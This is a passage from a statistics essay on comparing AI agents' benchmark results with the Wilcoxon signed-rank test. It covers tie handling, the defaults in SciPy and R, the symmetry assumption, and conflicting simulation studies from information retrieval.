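With the zeros dropped, B's lead is not significant when the twelfth task ties, but it becomes significant if B does slightly worse on that task. This happens because the tiny loss takes rank 1, which adds only 1 to the negative sum but raises the ranks of all ten wins by one. When the task ties and is dropped, the wins don't get those higher ranks. Under Pratt's rule, the result for a tie falls between the results for a small win and a small loss. Pratt also proved that, under his rule, raising B's scores can never turn a significant lead for B into a non-significant one.

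Neither rule is always more powerful. *On methods of handling ties in the Wilcoxon signed-rank test* (Conover, 1973) compared their efficiency, which is roughly how many observations each needs to reach the same power in large samples. Pratt's rule was more efficient when all possible values of the difference were equally likely under the null hypothesis and higher values were steadily more likely under the alternative. Wilcoxon's was more efficient when the differences followed a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in a series of coin flips.

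The binomial case arises in agent evaluation when both agents have a 50% chance of passing each run on every task. If each agent makes k runs per task, the difference in passes has the same distribution as the number of heads in 2k coin flips, minus k. With three runs per agent, the efficiency formulas imply that Pratt's rule needs about 102 tasks for every 100 that Wilcoxon's needs to detect a small advantage for one agent. That difference is too small to matter when planning a benchmark. Real benchmarks mix easy and hard tasks, so Pratt's rule could also need fewer tasks than Wilcoxon's.

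Dey, Manjourides and Randles (2019), in *On Zeroes in Sign and Signed Rank Tests*, object more broadly to deleting zeros. They argue that the standard advice to analyse the data as though the zeros did not exist is at odds with the objectives of most such analyses. Their argument has some merit when two agents tie on 90% of tasks, because the ties show that switching agents would rarely change the outcome, even though they don't show which agent is better. Krauth (1973), in *An Asymptotic UMP Sign Test in the Presence of Ties*, showed that a version of the one-sided sign test that takes the zeros into account is the most powerful test in large samples.

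For agent comparisons, Pratt's rule behaves better when a single run changes, and Wilcoxon's does when someone adds easy tasks. Either is defensible if the evaluator chooses it before seeing the results.

### What SciPy and R do by default

In 2011 a user of R's mailing list asked why R's signed-rank routines gave different p-values for the same data. Dalgaard (2011), in *The three routines in R that calculate the wilcoxon signed-rank test*, replied that there were six ways to calculate the p-value, because zeros can be handled in two ways and each allows an exact p-value, a normal approximation or a normal approximation with a continuity correction. His example had eleven differences, two of them zero, with the same ranks as an example of Pratt's. Dropping the zeros gave an exact p-value of 0.055 and an approximate one of 0.051, while ranking them gave 0.090 and 0.081.

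Fifteen years later, the defaults still differ. SciPy drops zeros by default. If there are any ties or zeros, it goes through every sign pattern for benchmarks of 13 or fewer tasks and uses the tie-corrected normal approximation, without a continuity correction, for larger ones. Explicitly requesting the exact method is worse, because SciPy then compares the tied rank sums with the distribution for untied ranks.

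R used to fall back on the normal approximation whenever there were ties. It did so even if the user requested an exact p-value, and printed a warning (Viechtbauer, 2021, *about a p-value < 2.2e-16*). Since version 4.6.0, from April 2026, R can do exact inference with ties, keeping the observed ranks fixed (R Project, *CHANGES IN R 4.6.0*). It does this by default for fewer than 50 values, according to the R Project's help page, *Wilcoxon Rank Sum and Signed Rank Tests* (2026). The same page shows that R's exact p-values now follow Pratt's treatment of zeros, and that its approximate ones will too from version 4.7.0.

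These are the default two-sided p-values for the two examples in this section.

| Software | 40 tasks, one run each, split 14 to 4 | 10 tasks, ten runs each, two ties |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SciPy 1.18 | 0.018 | 0.039 |
| R before 4.6.0 | 0.020 | 0.042 |
| R 4.6.0 | 0.031 | 0.055 |

An R user who updated the software in spring 2026 and reran an old script on the ten tasks would have seen the result change from significant to not significant.

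The continuity correction in older versions of R is also the wrong size for pass/fail data. It moves W+ by 0.5, which suits untied ranks, where W+ changes in steps of 1. With 18 discordant tasks of rank 9.5, W+ changes in steps of 9.5, so the right correction is half a step, or 4.75. This is why older versions of R give p = 0.020, while McNemar's test with continuity correction gives p = 0.034.

Rounding error can distort the result more than any of these choices. Computers store 2/3 as a slightly smaller number, so subtracting it from 1 gives 0.33333333333333337, whereas 1/3 minus 0 gives 0.3333333333333333. Software that compares these numbers digit by digit treats them as different sizes. Suppose each agent attempts each task three times. On six tasks A passes twice and B passes three times, and on two others A passes once and B never passes. All eight differences have the same size, so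 the signed-rank test should give the sign test's p-value of 0.289. If the analyst gives SciPy the raw success rates, it ranks both losses below all six gains and returns a p-value of 0.031.

SciPy's developers warn in the documentation that rounding error can make equal differences look unequal, and they recommend rounding the differences before running the test. For agent results, it is simpler to subtract numbers of passes instead of pass rates, since whole numbers have no rounding error. The R Project (2026) recorded in its May development log that R will by default treat values as tied if they agree to seven significant digits.

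When there are ties, readers therefore can't reliably reproduce a p-value labelled only "Wilcoxon signed-rank test". A paper needs to give the number of tasks, the runs per task, how many tasks tied and how it treated the zeros. It also needs to state whether the p-value is exact or approximate, whether there was a continuity correction, and which software and version produced it. Few papers report this much. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) cites a survey of more than 400 benchmark papers in which only 16% reported any statistics. Publishing each agent's pass count on every task would make most of these details unnecessary, because readers could run whichever version of the test they preferred.

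## What does the test assume about the differences, and what does a rejection mean?

The signed-rank test computes its p-value by treating the sign of each paired difference as a fair coin flip. This is the right model if the differences are symmetric about zero, meaning that a difference of +0.3 is as likely as one of −0.3, and likewise for every other size. If they aren't symmetric, the test can reject the null hypothesis even when the two agents have equal average success rates.

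### What the p-value depends on

Formal statements of the test often include assumptions that the p-value doesn't need. For example, Bargiotas, Kalogeratos and Vayatis (2023), in *A framework for paired-sample hypothesis testing for high-dimensional data*, assume that the differences are independent draws from a single continuous distribution that is symmetric around its median. Benchmark tasks vary in difficulty, so their differences rarely come from a single distribution, but counting sign patterns gives a valid p-value without that assumption. Continuity rules out ties, which the analyst can handle with average ranks. The p-value does require that the result on one task not influence the result on another, which may fail for tasks from the same code repository. It also requires that the analyst can order the differences by size, and that the difference on every task is symmetric about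 zero under the null hypothesis.

The ranking of differences in success rate depends on how they are measured. Suppose B raises the success rate from 50% to 70% on one task and from 90% to 99% on another. In percentage points, the first gain is larger, so it gets the higher rank. By the ratio of failure rates, the second is larger, because B fails a tenth as often as A on that task and three-fifths as often on the other. Textbooks disagree about the kind of scale the test requires. Of the 25 that Urbano reviewed, several recommend the test for ordinal data, meaning scores that have an order but no fixed unit, while one argues that ranking the differences only makes sense if the scores have a fixed unit. In *Time for a Change* (2016), a tutorial on comparing classifiers, Benavoli, Corani and colleagues say that the test compares differences only qualitatively, by their order of size.

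### Identical agents and equal averages

If two agents behave identically on every task, swapping their labels on any task leaves the distribution of results unchanged. This property, called exchangeability, makes the distribution of the difference between their scores symmetric around zero. Suppose both agents pass a task 95% of the time and each gets ten runs. Each agent's pass count is usually nine or ten, with a tail of lower scores, so its distribution is far from symmetric. But the outcome "A passes ten, B passes eight" is exactly as likely as "A passes eight, B passes ten", so the difference is symmetric. The same holds for a task that both agents nearly always fail. The exact signed-rank test therefore keeps its Type I error rate at or below 5% for identical agents, however easy or hard the tasks are.

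This argument requires the same number of runs for both agents. Suppose an evaluator runs a baseline agent hundreds of times on each of 50 tasks and finds a success rate very close to 0.9 on every task. The evaluator then runs an exact copy of that agent once per task. The copy passes about 45 tasks, with a difference of roughly +0.1 on each, and fails about five, with a difference of roughly −0.9 on each. The five failures take ranks 46 to 50, so W− is 240 and W+ is 1,035. The p-value is about 0.0001, which would lead the evaluator to conclude that the copy is better than the original. Swapping the labels would change the pattern of results, because one agent's scores can take hundreds of values and the other's only two.

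Two agents can have the same average success rate without behaving identically, because B's gains needn't be the same size as its losses. Urbano therefore describes the null hypothesis of the signed-rank test as having two parts, that the mean difference is zero and that the differences are symmetric. The test might reject because either part is false.

With partial credit, the test can reject the null hypothesis even when both agents have the same average score on every task. Suppose A always scores 0.1 on a task, while B scores 1 a tenth of the time and 0 otherwise. Both average 0.1, but A scores higher nine times in ten, so a benchmark full of such tasks would produce a significant result in A's favour.

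### Fifty tasks on which two agents tie overall

Suppose each agent makes ten runs on each of 50 tasks, with these invented results.

| Tasks | Agent A | Agent B | Paired difference (B − A) | Average rank | Rank sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 45 | 0.9 | 1.0 | +0.1 | 23 | W+ = 1,035 |
| 5 | 0.9 | 0.0 | −0.9 | 48 | W− = 240 |

Each agent passes 450 of its 500 runs. Under the null hypothesis, W+ has a mean of 637.5 and, with the tie correction, a standard deviation of 94. So z = 397.5/94 = 4.2, and the p-value is about 0.00002 (0.00001 with the exact method). The mean difference is zero, so a paired t-test gives t = 0 and a p-value of 1.

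If A instead passes all ten runs on the five tasks where B fails, it passes 455 runs to B's 450, a lead of one percentage point. The five differences in A's favor grow from 0.9 to 1.0, but they already had the highest ranks, so W+, W− and the p-value stay the same. The signed-rank test still favors B, and the result is still highly significant.

Adding tasks makes the problem worse. With ten tasks in the same proportions, nine small wins and one large loss, the exact p-value is 0.09. With fifty, it falls to 0.00001, although the agents' averages are equal in both cases. When the differences are asymmetric, W+ drifts further from the mean the test assumes as the sample grows. Urbano contrasts this with the t-test, which becomes more accurate as the sample grows because averages of many values are approximately normal whatever the shape of the data.

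Real results would be noisier than those in the table. If 90% were A's true success rate on the 45 easy tasks, rather than its measured rate, A would pass all ten runs on about a third of them by luck, and those tasks would tie. Dropping the ties leaves about 29 wins for B and five large losses. A typical p-value is then about 0.02, so noise between runs weakens the effect but does not remove it.

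The test is right to reject the hypothesis that the agents are identical, since B never solves five tasks that A usually solves. But the rejection isn't evidence that B has the higher average success rate, although papers would normally report it that way.

### Ceilings and floors

A success rate can't exceed 1, so if A passes a task 90% of the time, B can gain at most 0.1 but can lose as much as 0.9. Because of this ceiling effect, a comparison with a strong baseline can show many small gains and a few large losses, as in the fifty-task example. Shortening old command output, as in the harness that Lewis tested, could plausibly produce this pattern.

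The asymmetry is reversed when the baseline is weak. Suppose A passes every task 10% of the time, and B has a new tool that lets it always solve five of the 50 tasks but uses so much context that it never solves the other 45. Both agents average 10%. B has 45 small losses and five large gains, and the signed-rank test favours A with the same p-value of 0.00002. An evaluator who relied on the test would discard B, even though it had gained a new ability. On a benchmark that mixes easy and hard tasks, the two effects may partly cancel, but only by chance.

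The best evidence that bounded scores lead to asymmetric differences in practice comes from search engines. Urbano took 1,209 submissions to the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), where research groups test search systems on shared sets of queries, and compared every pair within the same track and year, which gave 53,703 sets of paired differences. Urbano measured the skewness of each set, a number that is zero for a symmetric distribution and grows in size as one tail becomes longer than the other. The median size was about 0.5 and the 90th percentile about 1.5, well above what symmetric distributions with equally heavy tails would produce. In the fifty-task example the skewness is −2.7, a size close to the 99th percentile of the search data. Agents might be more or less prone to such collapses than search engines, because a single wrong step can fail a whole task but averaging over repeated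 runs reduces some of the damage.

### The sum of two random differences

The signed-rank test favours B on the fifty tasks because W+ is the number of positive pairwise averages of the differences. Of the 1,275 averages in the example, 1,035 are positive because they pair one small gain with another (or with itself). Every average that involves a loss is negative. As the number of tasks grows, the share of positive averages approaches the probability that two randomly drawn differences add up to more than zero, which here is 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81.

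*Multivariate Symmetry* (2023), which extends the test to several measurements at once, gives the condition under which the signed-rank test is consistent, meaning that its power approaches 100% as the sample grows. The test is consistent exactly when the probability that two independently drawn differences have a positive sum is not one half. If that probability is one half, the pseudomedian is zero. Differences between agents are often exactly zero or cancel exactly, so for agents the condition is better stated as positive sums being more likely than negative ones, or the reverse.

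The sign test, the signed-rank test and the t-test can all give different answers, depending on how many tasks B loses. In this table, which again uses 50 tasks, B wins by 0.1 and loses by 0.9 each time.

| B's wins and losses | Mean difference | Sign test | Signed-rank test | t-test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 45 and 5 | 0 | B ahead, p < 0.0001 | B ahead, p = 0.00002 | p = 1 |
| 35 and 15 | −0.20 | B ahead, p = 0.007 | p = 0.94 | A ahead, p = 0.004 |
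| 25 and 25 | −0.40 | p = 1 | A ahead, p = 0.002 | A ahead, p < 0.0001 |

In the middle row, the sign test finds B significantly ahead, the t-test finds A significantly ahead, and the signed-rank test finds almost no evidence of a difference. With differences of these two sizes, the sign test switches from favoring A to favoring B when B wins half the tasks, and the t-test switches when B wins 90%. The signed-rank test switches at 71%, because 0.71 squared is about one half. So asymmetry can make the signed-rank test miss a real difference in means, as well as suggest one that doesn't exist.

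### Is it a test of the median?

Urbano counts 11 of the 25 textbooks as explicitly describing the signed-rank test as a test of the median, and agrees with them. This description holds if the differences are symmetric, because their median, mean and pseudomedian are then the same number, and a test of one is a test of the others. Without symmetry, it can fail. In the middle row of the table, the median difference is +0.1, but the signed-rank p-value is 0.94. If B won 300 of 500 tasks by 0.1 and lost the other 200 by 0.9, the median difference would still be +0.1, but the signed-rank test would favor A with a p-value far below 0.0001.

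Li and Johnson (2014) trace the confusion to two tests that share a name and a statistic. The first tests whether the differences are symmetric about zero. It assumes nothing about their shape, so a rejection means that they are either shifted away from zero or lopsided. The second assumes that the differences are symmetric around some unknown centre, their median, and a rejection means that this centre isn't zero. Li and Johnson propose calling the first the "test for symmetry based on signed-rank statistic" and the second the "test for median based on signed-rank statistic".

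The software documentation describes the first of these. R's help page gives the null hypothesis as a distribution of differences that is symmetric about a stated value, normally zero, and SciPy's documentation describes a test of whether the differences are symmetric about zero. Researchers who report that "B is significantly better than A" draw the conclusion of the second, which depends on an assumption that the software doesn't check and that they may not know they are making. Urbano estimates that a reader who relied on just one of the 25 textbooks would have about a 50% chance of missing the symmetry assumption.

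According to *Sign-Rank Test*, lecture notes for the statistics course ST551, the signed-rank test is neither consistent nor asymptotically exact as a test of the mean or the median without the assumption that the differences are symmetrically distributed. Because it isn't asymptotically exact, its Type I error rate doesn't settle at the stated level in large samples. If the distribution is symmetric, both properties hold, but the t-test and the sign test would then answer the same questions without needing the assumption.

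In *Wilcoxon signed rank test and its requirements*, a reply on R's mailing list, the biostatistician Thomas Lumley (2010) prefers to describe the test as a test of whether the median pairwise mean, also called the pseudomedian, is zero. Lumley also points out that the mean is almost the only summary for which the difference between two groups' summaries equals the summary of the paired differences. Suppose A's success rates on three tasks are 0.0, 0.5 and 0.9, and B's are 0.6, 0.4 and 0.8. B's median is higher, 0.6 against 0.5, but the median of the differences, B minus A, is −0.1.

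As a result, pairwise signed-rank tests may produce a cycle instead of a ranking. Suppose three agents attempt 600 tasks. On the first 200, A, B and C have success rates of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4. On the next 200 the order is B, C, A, and on the last 200 it is C, A, B, with the same three rates each time. Every agent averages 0.5. A beats B by 0.1 on 400 tasks and loses by 0.2 on 200, and the signed-rank test puts B ahead with a p-value of 0.014. By the same calculation, C is significantly ahead of B, and A is significantly ahead of C.

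### A corrected version

Ammous, Bouaziz and colleagues (2022) show in *The robusTest package* that if the differences are not symmetric, the test has the wrong Type I error rate even for the null hypothesis that the pseudomedian is zero. Lumley says that the test needs no assumptions for this hypothesis, which is right about the quantity the statistic tracks but not about the p-value. The usual variance formula for W+ treats the sign of each difference as a fair coin flip, independent of the difference's size. If losses tend to be larger than gains, sign and size are related, and W+ can vary more or less than the formula implies.

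Their correction estimates the variance from the data. Let U be the number of pairs of different tasks whose paired differences add up to more than zero. The corrected statistic is

W′ = √n × (2U/(n(n − 1)) − 1/2) / √V, where V = 4 Var(F(−D))

Here D is a task's paired difference, and F(x) is the share of differences no larger than x. V is four times the variance of F(−D) across tasks. In large samples, W′ follows a standard normal distribution when the pseudomedian is zero. If the differences are also symmetric and untied, the values of F(−D) spread evenly between 0 and 1, so their variance is 1/12 and V is 1/3, as in the usual formula.

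Suppose that, across a large population of tasks, B wins 71% of tasks by 0.1 each and loses the rest by 0.9 each, which puts the pseudomedian on the borderline. V is then 0.41, and the ordinary tie-corrected test would reject about 9% of the time instead of 5%. The correction removes these excess rejections.

This test still favours B in the fifty-task comparison. F(−D) is 0.1 on the 45 tasks that B wins and 1 on the five that it loses, which makes V about 0.30. U is 990 out of 1,225 pairs, so W′ is 4.0, barely lower than the ordinary z of 4.2. The pseudomedian is +0.1, so a better-calibrated test of it still rejects. Benavoli and colleagues' Bayesian version of the signed-rank test also drops the symmetry assumption, but it would favour B too, because it estimates how often two differences add up to a positive number.

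The paper's printed formula for estimating V leaves out the factor of four, so anyone who programs the correction from it will get a W′ twice as large as it should be. The derivation also assumes that scores never tie, and it counts pairs that sum to exactly zero as if they favoured A. Such pairs are common in agent results, so the analyst would need to count each as half and adjust the variance to match.

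### When B's lead is the right answer

B wins on 90% of the fifty tasks, so for one job chosen at random from tasks like these, there is a 90% chance that B is the better agent. The signed-rank test concerns the sum of two differences, which corresponds to doing two jobs. B has the higher expected number of successes on 81% of such pairs. This advantage shrinks as the number of jobs grows. Over ten jobs, B has more expected successes 35% of the time, A has more 26% of the time, and they tie otherwise. Over thousands of jobs, only the mean matters, and the two agents have the same mean.

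The pseudomedian may therefore suit a reader who wants to know about the typical task, especially if failures are easy to notice and A is available as a fallback. But the two-job question is an odd one to choose on purpose, and the sign test is a more direct way to learn about a single typical task.

A more general defence is that the distinction often makes no practical difference. Lumley explains that if an intervention helps everyone or harms everyone, apart from measurement error, the mean, the median and the pseudomedian all point in the same direction. He adds that many reputable statisticians seem to think such simplifying assumptions are good approximations in many situations. For agents, the assumption is more plausible when B is A with a stronger model than when B follows a different strategy, such as splitting a task between several subagents.

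The signed-rank test assumes symmetric differences, but it tolerates extreme values and loses little power. *Error-free milestones in error prone measurements* (2009) gives its efficiency relative to the t-test as 3/π, or 0.955, when the differences are normal, so it would need about 105 tasks to match the power of a t-test with 100. When some pairs are much noisier than others, it can need far fewer tasks than the t-test. According to the same paper, the one advantage of methods based on means is that they remain consistent without symmetry.

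### Testing for symmetry first

Benavoli and colleagues say that, strictly, the signed-rank test should be run only if the differences first pass a test for symmetry. They follow common practice and skip this step because it makes the procedure cumbersome and adds another hypothesis test, which requires a correction for multiple testing.

They also warn that failing to reject symmetry does not prove it. This matters most when the asymmetry comes from a few rare, large losses, as in the fifty-task example. Suppose B loses badly on one task in ten across the whole population, and the benchmark has only ten tasks. The chance that the benchmark contains none of the bad ones is 0.9^10, or 35%. In that case all ten differences are +0.1, and no symmetry test could detect the asymmetry. The signed-rank p-value would be 0.002 in B's favour, although the agents' true averages are equal.

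The symmetry test itself can also be a poor choice. Ammous and colleagues suggest taking the largest gap between the cumulative distribution of the differences and that of the same differences with every sign reversed, then multiplying it by √n. On the fifty tasks the largest gap is 0.8, which gives 5.7, far above the large-sample 5% threshold of about 2.2. But this is a test of symmetry about zero, so it also rejects when B is better by exactly 0.1 on every task, a case in which the signed-rank test would give the right answer. A useful pre-test has to check the shape separately from the location by first subtracting an estimate of the centre, and that estimate adds uncertainty.

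An evaluator who finds asymmetry has to switch to a test of the mean, and could have started with that test if the mean was the quantity of interest. Choosing the test after looking at the data also changes the Type I error rate of the whole procedure. Listing the tasks with the largest differences is more informative. In the fifty-task example, the list would start with the five tasks that A solved in nine runs out of ten and B never solved.

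## How often does the test mislead on realistic benchmark data?

The invented fifty-task example shows that the signed-rank test can indicate that one of two equally good agents is better, but not how often this happens. Most of the evidence on frequency comes from information retrieval, the study of search engines. Researchers in that field run two systems on the same queries, typically 50, and score each system's list of results on every query, so a query corresponds to a task in an agent benchmark.

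Researchers have argued about the test for decades, and similar-looking simulations have led to opposite conclusions. Most of the disagreement comes from how researchers define "equally good" in each simulation.

### Disagreement on real search results

According to surveys that Urbano cites, about 65% of papers in the field use the t-test and 25% use the signed-rank test. The choice would matter little if the two usually gave similar p-values. Smucker, Allan and Carterette (2007), in *A Comparison of Statistical Significance Tests for Information Retrieval Evaluation*, checked whether they do on 18,820 pairs of systems from five years of TREC. They scored the systems by average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when relevant documents appear nearer the top of the list.

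In one pair, system A averaged 0.258 over 50 queries and system B averaged 0.206. The sign-flip permutation test on the mean gave a p-value of 0.014 and the t-test gave 0.015. The signed-rank test gave 0.056, and the sign test gave 0.32 because A was ahead on only 29 of the 50 queries. A's lead probably came in part from a few large wins, whose influence is reduced by ranking. The signed-rank test gave a higher p-value here than the tests on the mean, the reverse of the fifty-task example.

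The same gap appeared across the whole collection. Smucker and colleagues excluded the pairs for which every test gave a p-value below 0.0001, which left 11,986 pairs. On these, the p-values from the t-test and the permutation test had a root mean square difference of 0.007, while those from the signed-rank test differed from each of them by 0.153. Among pairs where at least one of the mean-based tests gave a p-value between 0.01 and 0.1, the signed-rank test's p-value still typically differed by about 0.06, enough to move a result across the 0.05 threshold.

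Smucker and colleagues concluded that researchers should stop using the signed-rank test to compare means. They didn't call the test invalid, but they objected that a researcher who reports a difference in means and then tests a rank sum has tested a different quantity from the one reported. They treated the permutation test as the truth, so they counted a signed-rank result as a "false alarm" if it was significant and the permutation result was not.

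In 2020, Parapar, Losada and colleagues raised a fair objection to this yardstick in *Using Score Distributions to Compare Statistical Significance Tests for Information Retrieval Evaluation*. The permutation test itself declares a difference between identical systems about 5% of the time, and a test that disagrees with it in such a case is right. Real competition data can't settle the matter because nobody knows which systems are truly equal, but a simulation can because its designer decides which ones are.

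### Simulating systems with equal averages

Before running simulations, Urbano (2026) asked why so many researchers regard the signed-rank test as the safe choice, and reviewed 25 statistics textbooks. Eleven were general, six covered non-parametric methods, and eight were written for particular fields such as psychology or engineering. Ten of the 25 offer a table or decision tree for choosing a test, and most of these are based on whether the method is "parametric" or on the scores' type of scale. Eighteen describe non-parametric methods as free of one kind of assumption or another, and nine call them "distribution-free".

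The books are no clearer about the t-test. Its p-value depends on the mean of the differences being approximately normal, but only two of the 25 apply the normality assumption to that mean, and only ten discuss large samples. A reader who follows the decision trees would choose the signed-rank test for almost any benchmark, because scores bounded between 0 and 1 are never exactly normal.

To test that advice, Urbano simulated differences at six levels of skewness taken from real data, the 53,703 pairs of search systems. The levels ranged from 0.25, which about a quarter of the pairs fall below, to 5, which only one pair in a thousand exceeds. At each level, the simulation drew 100,000 samples of 5, 50, 500 and 5,000 differences from distributions with a mean of zero, and ran both tests on every sample at the 0.05 level. A well-behaved test of the mean should therefore reject 5% of the time.

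| Skewness | Pairs of search systems with less skew | Signed-rank, 50 queries | t-test, 50 queries | Signed-rank, 500 queries | t-test, 500 queries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.25 | 25% | 5.2% | 5.1% | 7.7% | 5.1% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 6.1% | 5.2% | 15.6% | 5.1% |
| 1 | 75% | 9.2% | 5.4% | 45.2% | 5.1% |
| 1.5 | 90% | 14.1% | 5.8% | 75.7% | 5.1% |
| 3 | 99% | 31.6% | 7.5% | 99.2% | 5.4% |
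| 5 | 99.9% | 49.3% | 9.8% | 100% | 5.8% |

At the skewness of a typical pair, the signed-rank test's false rejection rate is close to the intended level with 50 queries. The rate is three times the intended level with 500 queries and reaches 84% with 5,000.

The error rate grows with the number of queries because the test detects whether the chance that two randomly drawn differences add up to more than zero differs from 50%. The 45.2% in the third row is what one would expect if that chance were about 55% (or 45%). A chance of 55% also predicts an error rate of 9.0% with 50 queries, close to the simulated 9.2%. For sizes that Urbano didn't simulate, it predicts error rates of roughly 13% with 100 queries and 21% with 200.

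If we interpolate between the rows to average over the whole range of skewness in the search data, the Wilcoxon test's false rejection rate is roughly 9% with 50 queries and 30% with 500. The t-test's averages are 5.4% and 5.1%.

These averages may be too high, for two reasons. First, a sample of fifty differences rarely looks symmetric, even if it comes from a symmetric distribution. Samples of that size from a normal distribution have a median skewness of about 0.2. The search data are more skewed than that, but part of each pair's measured skewness is still noise. Second, in many of the 53,703 pairs, one system was much better than the other. If B returns almost nothing relevant, the differences are distributed much like A's scores, which are usually skewed. Type I errors concern only pairs with equal means, and those pairs may be less skewed than the full collection.

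The signed-rank test worked well whenever the differences were symmetric. With 50 or more queries, its error rate stayed between 4.7% and 5.1% for heavy tails (frequent extreme values), light tails and scores that could take only a few values. With heavy tails and 50 queries, the t-test's worst error rate was 4.5%, which is slightly too cautious, although heavy tails are the usual reason people give for avoiding the t-test.

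The t-test's error rate can also exceed the nominal 5% in small samples. With five queries, it was 7.0% at a skewness of 1 and 18.9% at a skewness of 5. With 50 queries and extreme skewness, it was still 9.8%. An evaluator with a few dozen tasks and one or two catastrophic differences shouldn't trust the t-test's nominal 5% either, although 9.8% is much closer to it than the 49.3% in the same row of the table.

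### Simulating the same system twice

Researchers at the University of A Coruña and their co-authors have repeatedly reached the opposite conclusion. In a 2020 study, Parapar and colleagues took 268 systems from five years of TREC. For each system and query, they fitted a model of the scores the system gives to relevant and irrelevant documents. They drew 1,000 documents from the model and sorted them by score to produce an artificial list of results. They then drew again from the same model to produce a second list, as though the system had answered the query twice.

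Doing this for all 50 queries yields 50 paired scores from two copies of one system, so any significant difference is a Type I error. The study repeated this 1,000 times for each system. The signed-rank test and the permutation test rejected close to 5% of the time. The t-test, the sign test and the bootstrap rejected less often, particularly with few queries.

To measure power, the study then improved one copy by raising the average score of relevant documents in small steps up to 30%, which moves those documents up the list. With more than about 30 queries, the signed-rank and sign tests detected the improvement most often, and the study recommended either over the t-test.

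Parapar, Losada and Barreiro (2021), in *Testing the tests*, rebuilt the simulation with a model based on how the chance of relevance changes down the ranked list, rather than on document scores. They concluded that the signed-rank test was the most reliable and that the field should adopt it as its standard.

In 2025, Otero, Parapar and Barreiro, in *Towards Reliable Testing for Multiple Information Retrieval System Comparisons*, extended the method to experiments with several systems. Comparing ten systems with one another takes 45 tests, which calls for a correction. The one that did best in their study was the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which aims to keep the share of false positives among the significant results, called the false discovery rate, below a chosen level. It sorts the k p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest j for which

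p(j) ≤ 0.05 × j/k

and counts the j smallest as significant.

Otero and colleagues simulated 3, 5 and 10 copies of each of 129 systems and recorded how often each method found at least one significant difference between copies. With 50 queries, the signed-rank test with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure did so almost exactly 5% of the time. When they made the copies differ, this combination was the most likely of the corrected methods to detect every difference.

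Otero and colleagues also used real data from 35 systems on 687 queries, because other researchers had doubted that simulated improvements resemble real ones. They treated two systems as truly different if their averages over all 687 queries differed by more than 0.05%, and 590 of the 595 pairs met this threshold. They then drew random subsets of 10 to 100 queries and counted how many of the 590 differences each test detected. The signed-rank test again detected more than the t-test at every subset size.

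This last result is weaker than it looks because almost every pair counts as different, so a procedure that rejected every hypothesis without looking at the data would have scored 100%. If skewed differences make the signed-rank test reject too often, the extra rejections count as extra power. Otero and colleagues acknowledge that the five leftover pairs can't be assumed equal, so the real data provide no evidence about Type I errors.

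### Why the simulations disagree

*Statistical Significance Testing in Information Retrieval* (Urbano, Lima and Hanjalic, 2019) computed more than 500 million p-values and recommended the t-test. Parapar and colleagues criticized the study for fitting some standard statistical distributions to the search scores, arguing that data from such distributions naturally suit a test like the t-test.

The 2019 simulation combines the distribution of each system's scores across queries with a copula, a function that describes how two systems' scores are related on the same query, for instance whether they tend to fail on the same ones. After fitting both to a pair of real systems, the simulation replaced the second system's score distribution with the first's and drew new queries. The two artificial systems then have identical averages but can still have different strengths on individual queries.

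The three agents that formed a cycle in the previous section behave this way. Their success rates have the same overall distribution, but the differences between any two of them are skewed.

In the 2019 study, the t-test and the permutation test both had an error rate of 5% with 50 queries, and a bootstrap test had 5.9%. For average precision, the signed-rank test's error rate was higher than it should be and rose with more queries. Its power was slightly higher than the t-test's on some scoring measures and slightly lower on others, so its advantage in power was much smaller than the Coruña simulations suggest.

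The study also counted how often a test found a significant difference in favour of the worse system. When the true gap in average precision was 0.01, the t-test found a significant difference in 9.5% of samples of 50 queries, and about 7% of those significant results favoured the worse system. This error was more common with the signed-rank test. It is the most harmful error for someone choosing between two agents, and Type I error rates do not include it.

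Urbano, Corsi and Hanjalic (2021), in *How do Metric Score Distributions affect the Type I Error Rate*, reanalyzed the 2019 data to check the accusation of bias. They separated the effect of the score distributions from that of the copulas and found that the t-test did about equally well with every kind of score distribution, including flexible ones that assume no particular shape. The copulas had a much larger effect. For average precision with one of the standard distributions, the signed-rank test's error rate was 7.4% before adjusting for the mix of copulas and 5.8% after. For the Tawn copula, the only one of the 11 types that can produce lopsided differences, the adjusted error rate was 15.2%.

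One of their examples shows how much the copula matters. They gave two artificial systems the score distribution of a single real one. The score differences had a skewness of almost exactly zero when a symmetric copula joined the two systems, and −2.7 when a Tawn copula did.

The fitting procedure had picked the Tawn copula for only 22% of the pairs, so the signed-rank test's symmetry assumption held in most of the simulated comparisons. The 2019 study had therefore favored the signed-rank test. Urbano and colleagues admit that it might have been biased against the test in some cases, since a Tawn copula can preserve skewness that arose only by chance from TREC's choice of queries.

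Urbano gave a simpler explanation in 2026. In the Coruña simulations, one model produces both outputs, so the differences are symmetric, as they are for any two identical agents. The signed-rank test is guaranteed to have the right error rate when the differences are symmetric, so the simulations could not have revealed errors caused by asymmetry.

| Study | What makes the systems equal | Signed-rank errors at the 0.05 level | The comparison it resembles |
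| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Parapar and colleagues, 2020 | One model produces both outputs | About 5% | One agent run twice on the same tasks |
| Parapar and colleagues, 2021 | One model produces both outputs | About 5% | The same |
| Otero and colleagues, 2025 | One model produces 3 to 10 outputs | About 5% in the whole set, after correction, with 50 queries | Several copies of one agent |
| Urbano and colleagues, 2019 | Same distribution of scores over all queries | Above 5% for average precision, rising with more queries | Two agents with the same spread of scores but different strengths |
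| Urbano, 2026 | Mean difference of zero, with realistic skewness | 5% to 49% with 50 queries, 8% to 100% with 500 | Any two agents with the same average |

The studies therefore don't contradict one another about Type I errors. The Coruña result applies to an engineer who has tidied up a harness's code and wants to confirm that nothing changed. If the two versions behave identically, the signed-rank test will raise a false alarm about one time in twenty.

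Few comparisons between agents are like that. Two different models or harnesses almost certainly differ on some tasks, and the usual question is which agent has the higher average. The relevant simulations for that question fix the averages and let everything else vary.

The power advantage that the Coruña group found is partly real. Their improved system gets better in the same way on every query, even if chance makes it look worse on a few. In that case, as the previous section explained, the choice between the mean and the pseudomedian hardly matters, and the signed-rank test can need fewer pairs than the t-test when some pairs are much noisier than others. The simulations don't show whether the advantage is real when an agent gains on some tasks and loses on others, because none of the improved systems was designed to do that.

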